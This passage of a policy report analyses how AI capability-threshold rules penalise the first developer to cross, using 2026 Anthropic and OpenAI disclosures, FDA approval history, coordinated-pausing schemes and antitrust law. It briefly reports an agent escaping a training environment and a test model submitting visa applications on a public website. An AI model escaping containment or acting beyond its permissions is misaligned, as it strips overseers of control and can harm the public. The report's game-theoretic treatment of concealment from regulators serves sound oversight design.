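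The published estimate uses an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the threshold is two, the choice of method can decide whether a company has crossed it. A rule that used this measure would have to fix the method in advance, because otherwise a developer could choose the method that gave it more time.

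METR based its conclusions largely on evidence it could not publish. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is believable, since details of which training methods work would help a competitor, but the redactions also prevent outsiders from checking how close Anthropic was to the threshold. METR had kept the right to say that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know that some of the evidence is missing.

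Anthropic's announcement appeared in the prospectus for its planned stock market listing. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared three versions of the prospectus. In the first, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In the second, on 2 November, it acknowledged that this had happened before and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the third, on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. It did not say which models, how much acceleration it expected or when. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

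Crossing this threshold did not require Anthropic to stop anything. Under its policy, Anthropic plans to monitor AI development inside the company more closely, do more security research and assess alignment regularly, with outside review of its risk reports. It also recommends stronger measures for the whole industry but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, the day before the declaration. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month, and OpenAI also proposed limits that developers would share. Neither company paused in response to Anthropic's announcement.

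On 12 September, while METR was still at work, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the industry to slow down (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Anthropic's prospectus explains why the company did not slow down on its own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators but wants other restraints to apply to the whole industry, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to automate its own research.

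*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) roughly calculates how much that automation may speed up AI progress. Progress depends on both computing power and better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of improvement rises only with the square root of labour, so labour must become four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this to about ten because ideas become harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report that internal models make them about twelve times as productive.

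These numbers are uncertain, and self-reports of productivity are weak evidence. But even a much smaller gain would make an unreleased model valuable to a developer that is waiting to report, and its value would grow as the models improved.

### Timing, secrecy and release

According to the reporting condition in the previous section, the leader in a close race may test late or keep quiet under a first-only rule. In August, however, OpenAI announced a suspicion about Astra on the day of the finding. But OpenAI decided for itself how long to wait and when its safeguards were adequate, so it had much less to lose by reporting early than it would have under a rule that imposed a six-month hold. Its openness is therefore weak evidence that it would report as quickly if a regulator controlled the release.

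Anthropic's November statement looks more like late reporting. It came almost four months after 15 July, when METR thinks the company may already have crossed. But most of the METR and Anthropic researchers who worked on the question lean towards thinking it had not. Anthropic also had little to gain from hiding a crossing, since crossing did not stop it from doing anything. Slow evidence explains the delay at least as well, because test scores show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. The prospectus matters too, because a company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose a known risk, whatever its safety policy requires.

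A larger problem is that a developer that crossed a threshold and kept quiet undetected would not appear among these cases. The cases come from two companies that chose to speak, so they cannot show how often developers stay silent. METR's access to private data helps somewhat, but METR examined only one company, which had invited it in. Outsiders also cannot say with confidence who crossed first. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity on 1 September, almost five months after Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview for its hacking ability. Anthropic has published the most about research automation, but it may not be the furthest ahead.

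Both companies disclosed their conclusions more readily than their evidence. Anthropic said it withheld evidence to avoid helping competitors, whereas the calculation in the previous section was about hiding from a regulator. The two motives call for different remedies. A company that fears only its rivals might give a regulator everything in confidence, as Anthropic gave METR much of its internal data, but one that expects a report to trigger a hold would still have reason to withhold it.

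None of the cases shows a developer skipping a test to release sooner. Three involved a delay or a cancellation. In the fourth, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 one day before declaring that the company had met its research threshold. Anthropic wrote in the model's documentation that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the declaration concerned the company's expected rate of progress, while the documentation concerned a single model. Under Anthropic's policy, making the declaration first would not have affected the release. If a declaration had automatically triggered a six-month hold, Anthropic would have gained six months of sales by releasing the model a day earlier.

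The cases only partly fit the letter's claim about slowing down alone. Anthropic kept Mythos off general sale for nine weeks and OpenAI delayed Astra by several weeks, and there is no clear sign that a rival overtook either company as a result. In the three-developer example, however, the hold outlasts A's lead, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI volunteered for a delay that was clearly longer than its own lead.

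## What drug and device approval shows about the cost of being first

Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves how long to wait in 2026, so their cases are poor evidence of how an outside reviewer would treat whoever arrives first. Medicine offers better evidence because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides when companies may sell new drugs and medical devices. Its records go back decades and show who came first in each category and how long each approval took.

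### The first device and the second

Makers of high-risk devices, such as pacemakers and coronary stents, must run clinical trials and win FDA approval before they can sell them. Using the FDA's approval records, the economist Ariel Stern found in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) that the first device of a kind took 34%, or 7.2 months, longer to be approved than the next one.

Stern's doctoral dissertation, *Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (2014), contains an earlier version of the study and explains the comparison. The data run from 1977, the year after Congress gave the FDA authority over devices, to 2007. The FDA assigns each type of device a product code. Stern counted the first device in a new code as the pioneer and compared its approval time with that of the first follow-on device in the same code. The two figures imply that a typical pioneer waited about 28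 months and a typical follower about 21.

By Stern's rough calculation, the extra wait costs the pioneer at least 7% of the total cost of bringing the device to market, because the money already spent earns nothing in the meantime. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) cites an average of $75m for taking a high-risk device through approval, so 7% would be more than $5m. Stern also estimates the lost sales at about 8% of the device's lifetime revenue. The delay uses up 16 to 21% of the time a pioneer can expect to have the market to itself, which implies that it would otherwise sell alone for roughly three to four years.

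This is close to a direct measurement of a first-mover penalty, since it leaves out the part of the wait that both companies face. But Stern compares different companies' devices, and a pioneer may differ from a follower in more than when it applied. For example, the pioneer may submit a weaker application because it has no successful one to imitate. Some of the 7.2 months would then come from the company's inexperience, although that is also a result of going first.

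The penalty also seems to affect who goes first. In a conference abstract of the same study, Stern (2014) reported that the share of financially constrained firms was 25 to 52% lower among pioneers than among followers. A small company that cannot afford the longer wait can let a bigger one enter the category first.

### New technology or missing guidelines

The obvious explanation for the delay is that reviewers need time to understand an unfamiliar technology. If so, the penalty comes with careful review, and a drafter could do little about it. Stern tested this explanation using the FDA's coding system, which sometimes gives a device a new product code because its design has changed, even though it does the same job as older devices.

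One example is the implantable defibrillator, which detects a dangerous heart rhythm and corrects it with electrical pulses. The FDA had approved the first one by 1984. From the late 1990s it gave some newer models their own codes, including a group with two electrodes in the heart instead of one. By then reviewers knew how defibrillators worked and how to assess them. If unfamiliarity caused the delay, the first devices in the new codes should have been approved as quickly as followers, but they were still slow. More generally, once Stern accounted for whether a device was the first in its code, whether its technology was new did not further explain its approval time. The Washington Diplomat's *Too Slow or Too Sloppy* quotes Stern's conclusion that there was "something more administrative in the delays".

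The cause appears to be uncertainty about the application itself. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation* explains that the FDA was unsure how to assess results from different kinds of study, and companies were unsure what data to collect and present. Stern therefore looked at nine types of device for which the FDA had published formal guidance. After publication, approval times for later entrants fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* gives the reductions for four of these types: 6.6 months for drug-eluting stents, 5.5 for other stents, 4.9 for catheter ablation devices and 2.8 for heart valves.

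Nine types is a small sample, and the FDA may have published its guidance once it had enough experience to review devices faster anyway. The defibrillator result makes that less likely to be the full explanation, since the first device in a new product code still faced a longer review when the FDA had experience with the technology.

The timing of guidance affects the first-mover penalty as much as its content does. The FDA published these documents after the pioneers had gone through approval, so only later companies benefited. Late guidance speeds up the industry as a whole but widens the gap between the first company and the rest. To shrink that gap, a regulator has to publish guidance before it reviews the first product. Stern recommends that companies and the FDA develop evaluation standards together early in a product's development, before anyone applies.

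The FDA has done something similar for individual drugs since 2012. Under its Breakthrough Therapy Designation, senior regulators advise the developer of a promising treatment for a serious condition throughout its development. ITIF's *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025) describes a study which found that the programme can bring drugs to market sooner while maintaining safety standards.

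### What the first applicant pays for, and what it gains

Sometimes the FDA is deliberately stricter with the first device. Rogers explains that the agency puts a markedly new type of device in its strictest class because nobody knows the risks yet. The agency may move the type to a lower class once it has safety data from devices on sale. After that, a new company only has to show that its device is similar to an existing one, which costs $24m and takes ten months on average. When the FDA relaxed the rules for a type in this way, the number of new firms entering rose tenfold, and Rogers found no significant increase in serious injuries and deaths from defective devices.

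A drafter may not want to remove this kind of penalty, because strictness under uncertainty has benefits. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, studied coronary stents sold in the United States and the European Union between 2004 and 2013. The EU required less evidence before sale, and its doctors got the stents that reached both markets ten months earlier on average. While a stent was going through the additional US trials, its use in Europe grew and became steadier. Stents outside those trials showed neither pattern. Grennan and Town conclude that doctors were learning from the trials and valued what they learned. They estimate that the EU would have gained from requiring at least six more months of testing, and that US requirements were statistically indistinguishable from the optimal level. A developer can therefore recover part of what it loses during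 a hold through stronger demand, if the hold produces evidence that customers trust.

A first applicant can also influence the standard that its rivals must meet. Aboy, Crespo and Stern (2024), in *Beyond the 510(k)*, examined all 374 requests under the FDA's De Novo process, a route for new kinds of low- and moderate-risk device. Decisions took 338 days on average, compared with 150 for the simpler process open to similar devices that follow. The pioneer also has to supply the evidence that the new category is safe and effective, and it gets no period of exclusive sales in return, so on these facts going second looks better.

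Apple's heart-monitoring app for its watch is a counterexample. Apple ran a clinical study with 602 participants, and the FDA took only 28 days to decide. The agency then required clinical testing of later apps in the category, so rivals could use the simpler process but could not skip the studies. Aboy and colleagues warn that a first company with a very large dataset could push the required accuracy of a machine-learning product so high that others would struggle to enter. They expect both the easier path for followers and the higher standard to have stronger effects for software than for hardware. An AI regulator that copies the first developer's safeguards into its standard should check that each one is necessary for safety and that a competent rival could meet it without the first developer's private data.

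### Why early drugs do better

In drug review, being first has the opposite effect. Carpenter and colleagues (2010), in *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation*, found that the FDA favours the first drugs in a market over later ones. The difference is small. As Stern summarises the result, the second drug takes just over a week longer than the first, or about 1.2%. Stern (2013) pointed out that the first drug therefore gains a little time alone on the market, while the first device loses some.

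Carpenter and colleagues offer two explanations. One is regulatory capture, in which the regulator comes to favour the companies it oversees. The other is pressure from patients, which they call consumer co-optation. People with an untreated disease have a strong reason to press for the first drug, but much less reason to press for a second once they have one that works. In the model, the regulator treats the early drug more favourably even when the later one is an improvement.

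These explanations account for the advantage in drugs but not for the large disadvantage in devices, where patients also want treatment. Stern attributes the disadvantage to differences between drugs and devices. Drugs are fairly uniform, and the FDA has regulated them for much longer, so it knows what evidence to ask for even when a drug is the first for a disease. Devices vary so much that general rules for their trials are hard to write. The two results are consistent if settled procedures remove most of the penalty for being first and public demand then gives the first applicant a slight advantage.

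### A reward for the first generic

Elsewhere in drug law, Congress has deliberately rewarded being first. A generic drug maker that wants to sell before the original maker's patents expire can challenge them, but a successful challenge may allow its competitors to sell too, so each company would prefer that another pay for the lawsuit. Congress addressed this in 1984 by granting 180 days of exclusivity to the first company to file a generic application asserting that a patent is invalid or not infringed (Lietzan and Post, 2016, *The Law of 180–Day Exclusivity*). During that time, the FDA cannot approve a later application that challenges a patent on the same drug.

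Companies soon competed to file first. According to FDA Law Blog's *Rules?* (2024), they submitted one patent challenge after another, hoping to be the sole first applicant, until the FDA adopted a rule on when a challenge counts as valid.

The FDA's guidance *180-Day Exclusivity When Multiple ANDAs Are Submitted on the Same Day* (2003) also addressed ties between companies filing generic drug applications (ANDAs). Every company that files a substantially complete application with a patent challenge on the first day counts as a first applicant. These companies share the 180 days, so they can't block one another, but they still delay anyone who files later. Drugs with several patents raised a similar problem, because different companies could be first to challenge different patents. According to Pink Sheet's *"Shared" Generic Exclusivity In Multi-Patent Cases Speeds Launch*, the FDA moved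 to shared exclusivity there too, arguing that it would bring generics to market faster.

The reward can also delay competition. The 180 days normally begin when the first generic goes on sale, so a first applicant that never launches could keep its rivals waiting indefinitely. RAPS's *180-Day Exclusivity for Generics* lists six ways to forfeit the exclusivity, including failing to market the drug and making an agreement with the patent owner. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Gives Directions On Navigating Generic 180-Day Exclusivity Maze* notes that the Trump administration proposed, in a budget request, starting the 180 days as soon as a second generic was ready for approval. For certain drugs with too little generic competition, the FDA has a variant that gives 180 days to the first applicant to win approval, so applicants gain less by filing early and then stalling.

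### Colchicine

The first company to comply with the FDA's programme on unapproved drugs was rewarded with the removal of its competitors. Many old medicines had been on sale in the United States for decades without modern approval, and in June 2006 the agency set out a policy for them. One of these medicines was colchicine, a centuries-old treatment for gout. Mutual Pharmaceutical ran a one-week trial with 185 patients and in 2009 won approval for its version, Colcrys, with three years of exclusivity for treating acute gout. The FDA then ordered the unapproved versions off the market.

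The agency had a safety reason for doing so. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, said that without the review and proper labelling, the old standard of care would probably have continued "to the detriment of patients" (Drug Topics, *FDA orders halt to production and marketing of unapproved single-ingredient oral colchicine*).

The cost fell on patients and public insurers. Colchicine had sold for less than $0.50 a pill, according to U.S. Pharmacist (2020), but Colcrys cost $5. A study described in RheumNow's *Colchicine Approval Took Huge Toll on CMS* found that spending on colchicine by Medicaid, public insurance for people on low incomes, rose by 2,833%. Higher prices alone accounted for 58% of the increase. More than six companies were making generic colchicine by 2019, yet The Rheumatologist reports that a pill still cost over $4.74. The magazine also found that competition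 fell significantly across the 21 drugs approved under the programme between 2008 and 2017, though no other drug's price rose as dramatically.

The Rheumatologist reports that the FDA told rheumatologists it had hoped more manufacturers would complete the approval process. Manufacturers had little time to do so between the first approval and the order to stop selling.

The programme was structured like a sector-wide trigger, because one company's approval led to action against the others. An AI regulator could likewise require every developer at a given capability level to match the first safeguards it approves or withdraw its model. Developers could not then avoid the duty by staying behind the leader. But if only one developer is ready when the requirement takes effect, it gets a monopoly that it may have done very little to earn. The regulator can reduce this risk by giving the others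 time to comply, as regulators did with the grace period for tracing drugs through the supply chain, or by acting on all developers at once, as with restrictions on a whole class of drugs.

### What carries over to AI

The most useful finding for a drafter of AI rules is that missing guidelines, rather than new technology, slowed the first device. The uncertainty Stern described was about the content and format of an application, and a regulator can settle much of that in advance. It can publish what evidence it wants, who will review it and how long the review will take. It may have to revise the tests later, since nobody can write a perfect test for a capability that no model yet has. The defibrillator result also suggests keeping the same procedure from one threshold to the next. A regulator that started afresh for each new category of model could impose the penalty again each time, even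 on familiar technology.

The size of the penalty is harder to apply to AI, because AI developers have much shorter leads than device makers. If the three developers from earlier all faced a six-month hold, but A's review took 34% longer, as a pioneer's does in Stern's data, A would wait about eight months. It would then sell alone for two months instead of four, and its profit over the year would fall from $1,240m to $640m. A device maker loses only about a fifth of its time alone on the market to the same percentage delay.

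Release cycles also limit how long a review can usefully take. OpenAI's two Astra releases in 2026 were about two months apart. A review as long as the average De Novo decision, about eleven months, would end after the developer had replaced the model several times. For the same reason, evidence from a long trial is less useful for an AI model than for a stent that doctors keep using for years. Apple's 28-day review is closer to what AI would need, and Apple had already finished a large study when it applied.

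The small advantage for early drugs is a weak guide to AI. Patients who press for a new drug bear most of its risks themselves, whereas the victims of a cyberattack may never have used the model that made it possible. Customers' eagerness for a new model is therefore a poor reason to review it faster, even if they press the regulator as patients do.

The 180-day reward would be even harder to apply to AI. The FDA can tell who filed first from the application dates, but nobody outside a developer can easily tell when its model crossed a threshold. A prize for crossing first would also encourage developers to race towards the dangerous capability. If a legislature wants to offer a reward, it would be safer to give it to the first developer to show that its safeguards work. If several developers show this at about the same time, the FDA's treatment of ties is worth copying.

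The biggest difference is that an AI developer can use an unreleased model before submitting it for review. It may also cross a threshold during training, before it has run the test. A device maker chooses when to apply and generally cannot sell the device until the FDA approves it, so hiding a finished device brings in no money. A slow first review of a device delays the pioneer and discourages small firms from going first. With AI, such a delay could also discourage the leading developer from telling the regulator that the model exists.

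## Choosing who is bound: the first developer, those close behind, or the whole sector

When one AI developer crosses a capability threshold first, a rule can bind that developer alone, that developer and the rivals close behind it, or the whole sector. This choice determines whether the leader's rivals carry any burden. It therefore matters more than the speed of the first review, although a slow first review can penalise the leader even under a rule that treats everyone alike.

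### The case for each option

There are good reasons to bind the leader alone. It has the most dangerous model, and for a time the only one at that level. It earns the most from the model, so it can best afford safeguards. It is also best placed to develop them, because its staff can test them on the model that needs them. A regulator with few experts would then have only one company to supervise. The US government has already done roughly this. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, the executive branch imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for 18 days out of concern about their abilities.

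These reasons weaken once a rival catches up. In the three-developer example, B releases an equally dangerous model without safeguards in month 4, while A is on hold until month 6. Binding A alone protects the public only if rivals take longer to catch up than the hold lasts. Although A is best placed to develop safeguards, B and C will use them too, so A should not have to carry the whole burden of developing them.

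A rule can instead cover the rivals close behind. The urgent cases are those that will cross the threshold before anyone has working safeguards. That includes B, which is four months behind, but not C, which is nine months behind and can keep improving and selling harmless models in the meantime. However, the regulator has to estimate how far behind each company is, and the companies have reasons to mislead it. It can make a rough forecast from planned training compute and correct it with scores on shared tests.

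Binding the whole sector avoids the need for that estimate and any argument about who was first. A legislature can do this with an equal-hold rule, which pauses each developer for the same length of time when it crosses the threshold, or with a sector-wide trigger, which puts duties on every developer as soon as one crosses.

The table compares the options using the profits and six-month hold from the three-developer example. Each developer on hold pays its $200m for safeguards at the start.

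| Profit over 12 months ($m) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold for A only | 340 | 1,140 | 180 |
| Hold for A and B, C exempt | 940 | −80 | 240 |
| Equal hold for all three | 1,240 | 40 | −200 |

Exempting C permanently leaves A with a first-mover penalty of $300m, down from $900m when the rule binds A alone. It also lets C sell its dangerous model without safeguards from month 9, a month before B's model goes on sale. A rule that binds the first developer and those close behind should therefore exempt the others only until they cross the threshold.

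A sector-wide trigger can produce the same profits as the equal hold. Suppose all three developers stop work for six months when A reports, then pick up where they left off. B crosses in month 10 and C in month 15. If they built their safeguards during the pause and face no second hold, they release on those dates, as they would under the equal hold. But the pause also keeps B from having a dangerous model until month 10. Under the equal hold, B has one from month 4 that someone could steal or B could use in its own research.

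The trigger also changes A's incentive to report. If A stays silent until B reports in month 4, everyone stops until month 10, and A earns $40m instead of $1,240m. Waiting for B to report therefore costs A $1,200m, whereas under the first-only rule it gained A $1,400m.

### Coordinated pausing

The idea of a sector-wide trigger predates the 2026 cases. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, set out a scheme in 2023 with five steps:

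1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous abilities. A model "fails" if it shows one. The bar should be high, because a pause is so disruptive.
2. The developer of a model that fails stops training it and does not release it. It also stops work on similar models, restricts access to any that are already on sale, and publishes no related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
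4. The developer isolates the model, guards it against theft, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards. Other developers take corresponding measures where appropriate.
5. Work resumes when the models meet a safety threshold, which may need to be stricter than the threshold that triggered the pause.

Who has to stop depends on what "similar" means. Alaga and Schuett suggest judging similarity by architecture, size, training data or compute, but leave the definition to later research, so a drafter has to settle it. If "similar" means the same architecture, B may be exempt because it reached the same ability by another method. If it means any large model, C has to stop too. For a capability threshold, the natural measure is ability itself, with training compute as a substitute for models not yet tested.

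The scheme also applies "whenever, and each time" a model fails. Read literally, this would stop A again when B's model fails the same tests in month 10, even though A has already shown that its safeguards work. A rule can avoid this by allowing only one sector-wide pause for each capability level. Developers that reach that level later would only have to show that their own safeguards are adequate.

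Restricting models already on sale is harsh, but without it a developer can earn more by skipping the test than by reporting. Suppose A skips the test and releases in month 0. If B's report in month 4 pauses only unreleased models, A sells alone until month 10 and earns $3,240m over the year, even more than the $2,940m it could make this way under a first-only rule. If A has to withdraw its model during the pause and pay for safeguards, it earns $1,240m, exactly what it would have earned by reporting at once. Even a small fine would then make reporting the better choice.

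Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ mainly in what compels the other developers to stop.

| Version | What makes rivals pause | Who decides when work resumes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure after a developer publishes its results | Each developer | Any developer can ignore the pressure |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with financial penalties | The developers together | Antitrust law, and a developer may prefer to pay the penalty |
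| Mutual auditor | Each developer's contract with the same auditor | The auditor | Developers may not trust one auditor with so much power |
| Legal requirement | A statute backed by fines | The regulator | Slow to pass and open to lobbying |

They recommend the mutual auditor as the best balance between what would help and what companies might accept, and think the law should eventually require pausing. They offer no empirical evidence for the benefits, since nobody had tried the scheme. OpenAI's halt in August 2026 came close to the voluntary version, and Anthropic did not join it.

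One version of the pausing agreement avoids a direct contract between competitors. The Frontier Model Forum could make pausing a condition of membership and notify the other members when one member's model fails. But according to Just Security, SpaceXAI is not a member, nor are any startups or smaller companies, so a pause among members would leave those companies free to continue.

A pause may also achieve less than its length suggests. Developers who cannot run large training jobs can still improve their methods on small models, then apply those improvements to larger ones when the pause ends. Alaga and Schuett warn that this could cause a sudden jump in ability. Some safety research also makes models more capable. Alaga and Schuett suggest limiting the data and computing power available for research during a pause, though that would slow the work on safeguards that the pause is meant to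 allow.

### Antitrust law and the Banks–Schiff bill

Antitrust law is an obstacle whenever developers agree to stop together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act in the United States and Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibit agreements that restrict competition. An agreement to delay new products can look like an agreement to restrict output, and Alaga and Schuett warn that US courts may not accept a public benefit as a defence. They advise developers to make their commitments independently and to pass test results through an auditor or regulator. A legal duty to pause largely avoids the problem, because each company is obeying the government rather than an agreement with its rivals.

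The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill from the Democrat Adam Schiff and the Republican Jim Banks, would exempt agreements between companies to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI if their exclusive purpose was to reduce certain security risks. These risks include help with biological or cyber weapons, loss of human control, and AI that improves itself in ways that create those dangers. Before acting, the companies would have to send the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the scope of the restriction, but they would not need its approval. If someone sued, they would have to prove their good faith and their exclusive purpose. The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop a well-meant agreement that was likely to increase the risks overall.

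The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) lists price-fixing, market allocation, boycotts and monopolisation as conduct that would stay illegal. In the bill itself, that list applies only to the section on sharing information and assistance. For agreed delays, the main protection is the exclusive-purpose test. A drafter who borrows the text should consider applying the list to agreed delays as well.

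The sponsors introduced the bill on 23 July, and its latest recorded step is referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th) Legislative Design*. Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides lead the effort in the House. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had earlier secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill, before further negotiations. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, was still asking antitrust experts whether AI companies needed an exemption.

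Most of those experts said no. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the most common view was that existing law can distinguish real safety cooperation from collusion, though guidance from the enforcement agencies would help. One contributor warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards" in the name of safety. Another preferred direct regulation, arguing that the major developers had shown they lacked the right incentives.

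Just Security, whose authors advised the bill's sponsors, replies that agency guidance would not protect companies from private lawsuits or claims under state law. Companies can ask the agencies for an opinion about a plan, but the answer often takes months, which is a serious weakness if a pause has to start within days. Just Security also gives an example of cooperation that current law may be preventing. A recent executive order asks developers to give the government 30 days to review a frontier model before release. Several companies might be willing to allow more time, but each might fear losing ground by doing so alone.

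Even if the bill passed, it would only permit companies to pause together, not require them to, so it would help a leader only if its rivals also wanted to stop. It also would not change EU law, so companies that compete in Europe would need separate legal advice there.

### Limits that apply to every company

Two proposals from 2026 would set limits for all frontier developers, so that a company's burden would depend less on whether it was first.

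The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative ideas written about a week after the Pacing the Frontier letter, first proposes a temporary pause. Companies would have to spend all their computing power on serving customers and none on training. A longer-lasting version would require at least 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research, with the remaining 5% free for making models more capable. Auditors with the same access as a privileged employee would check these percentages.

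Companies would have to publish the safety research, including most of the code. The auditor would then not need to decide whether an experiment is about safety or capability, which is often unclear. A company that used its safety share for capability research would pay for all of that research and give its competitors the results. The AI Futures Project proposes starting with a safety share of about 5% and raising it if the system works.

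Another of its rules would allow companies to use AI in their own AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. This would reduce the reward for hiding a crossing. A developer that kept a new model secret could not use it to speed up its research until nine months after training ended, and by then a close rival would probably have caught up.

The AI Futures Project would prefer a system that limits risk directly, if a government could run it well. Several outside assessors would estimate the risk from each company, which might have to keep its estimated chance of causing an existential catastrophe below 1% per month. But such estimates are subjective, and officials could misuse them against a company they disliked. Limits on computing shares are harder to misuse in this way because they apply to every frontier company equally.

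The same percentage can still affect developers differently. A market leader may use most of its computing power to serve customers, while a challenger may have enough customers for only 40% of its capacity. To meet the 70% minimum, the challenger would have to cut its prices to attract more customers or leave almost a third of its computers idle. A fairer rule would let it use that spare capacity for published safety research.

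OpenAI's proposal of 30 November, *People must remain in control of the future*, is less detailed. It argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes two principles: the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and passing each threshold should require proof of adequate safeguards. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

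OpenAI would measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions of the next piece of text are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that Jakub Pachocki had proposed the measure a week earlier. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and does not depend on clever prompting. But two models with the same perplexity may differ greatly in hacking ability because of later training or better tools. A regulator could use perplexity to identify which developers are close to the leader, but would still need tests of dangerous abilities to decide who must stop.

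In its November post, OpenAI argues that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind. It says that in September it paused training and testing of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a training environment. OpenAI had already called for common measurements and incident reporting in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September. Constantin notes that the November post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

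It also leaves open whose proof would count, and the first-mover penalty depends on this. If each developer has to prove that its own safeguards work, A can move ahead as soon as it does. If A's proof raises the limit for everyone, B can catch up while A waits, then pass the threshold using work that A did.

### What other regulators have done

In 2010, the FDA stopped most trials of a class of experimental painkillers that block nerve growth factor, a protein involved in pain. Some patients taking Pfizer's version, tanezumab, had suffered joint damage so severe that they needed joint replacements. The FDA also halted competitors' trials, because drugs that work in the same way might cause the same harm. Trials resumed only after outside advisers backed further research in 2012.

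The FDA stopped the competitors because their drugs shared the mechanism suspected of causing the damage. An AI regulator would need a similarly specific reason, such as evidence that a rival's model has nearly the same dangerous ability. It would not be enough that both companies make large language models. The FDA also examined the evidence and made the decision itself, so Pfizer could not stop its competitors just by announcing a problem.

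A class-wide duty can also leave products on the market. In 2011, the FDA required the makers of long-acting beta-agonists, asthma drugs suspected of causing severe attacks, to run large safety trials in parallel. The results were reassuring, and in 2017 the agency removed its most prominent warning from products that combine these drugs with an inhaled steroid. Because each company ran its own trial, none had to pay to answer the question for the others. Six years would be far too long for AI, but AI models can be tested much faster. OpenAI needed less than four weeks to confirm its suspicion about Astra. A rule could require every frontier developer to run the same test within a month of the first crossing, without stopping anyone whose model passed.

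Under US chemicals law, regulators can extend the conditions placed on one company to others. The Toxic Substances Control Act requires a company to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before making a new chemical. The EPA may then issue an order with conditions, such as protective equipment for workers or limits on releases into water. That order binds only the company that applied. Once production starts, other companies could make the same chemical without the conditions, which would penalize the first mover. To prevent this, the EPA can issue a "significant new use rule", which requires any other company to notify the agency before making or using the chemical in a way that departs from the conditions. The EPA can then decide whether to restrict that company too.

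This procedure suits AI well, because a regulator can act quickly on the first case and write the general rule afterwards. But the general rule has to be in force before the next developer crosses the threshold. If B is four months behind A and extending the conditions to everyone takes a year, A will be bound and B free for eight months. A statute could avoid this gap by applying the first developer's conditions automatically to anyone who reaches the same level, unless the regulator decides otherwise.

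Financial regulators have moved between binding single companies and regulating activities across the industry. In 2014, the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of US regulators, designated the insurer MetLife as a company whose distress could threaten the financial system. The designation put MetLife under Federal Reserve supervision, which most of its competitors did not face. MetLife sued, and in 2016 a federal judge overturned the decision, partly because the council had not considered the cost to MetLife. In 2019, the council said it would try to address risky activities across the industry before designating individual companies. It dropped that priority in 2023.

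Neither orders against single companies nor rules on activities are enough alone. An order against one company requires evidence about that company, which has a strong incentive to challenge the order in court. A rule on activities treats competitors alike, but it may miss a danger that comes from one firm's size or its links with others. The danger from an AI model depends mainly on its capabilities, so a general rule should usually work better. A power to act against a single model would still be useful in an emergency, provided any order expires unless the regulator extends its terms to equally capable models.

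In October 2026, the White House required the whole sector to report security incidents after a disclosure by one company, as first reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). Anthropic had told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public website, 19 of them in August. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that a White House task force then announced that all AI companies must disclose and fix security incidents involving their models. The task force called this a national security obligation but specified no penalties or means of enforcement.

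Like California's, this reporting duty covers incidents, so it may miss a developer that crosses the threshold without causing one. But it shows that officials can respond to one company's disclosure without writing a rule that binds only the first developer, although Anthropic still suffered the publicity alone.

### Harmless laggards and strategic reports

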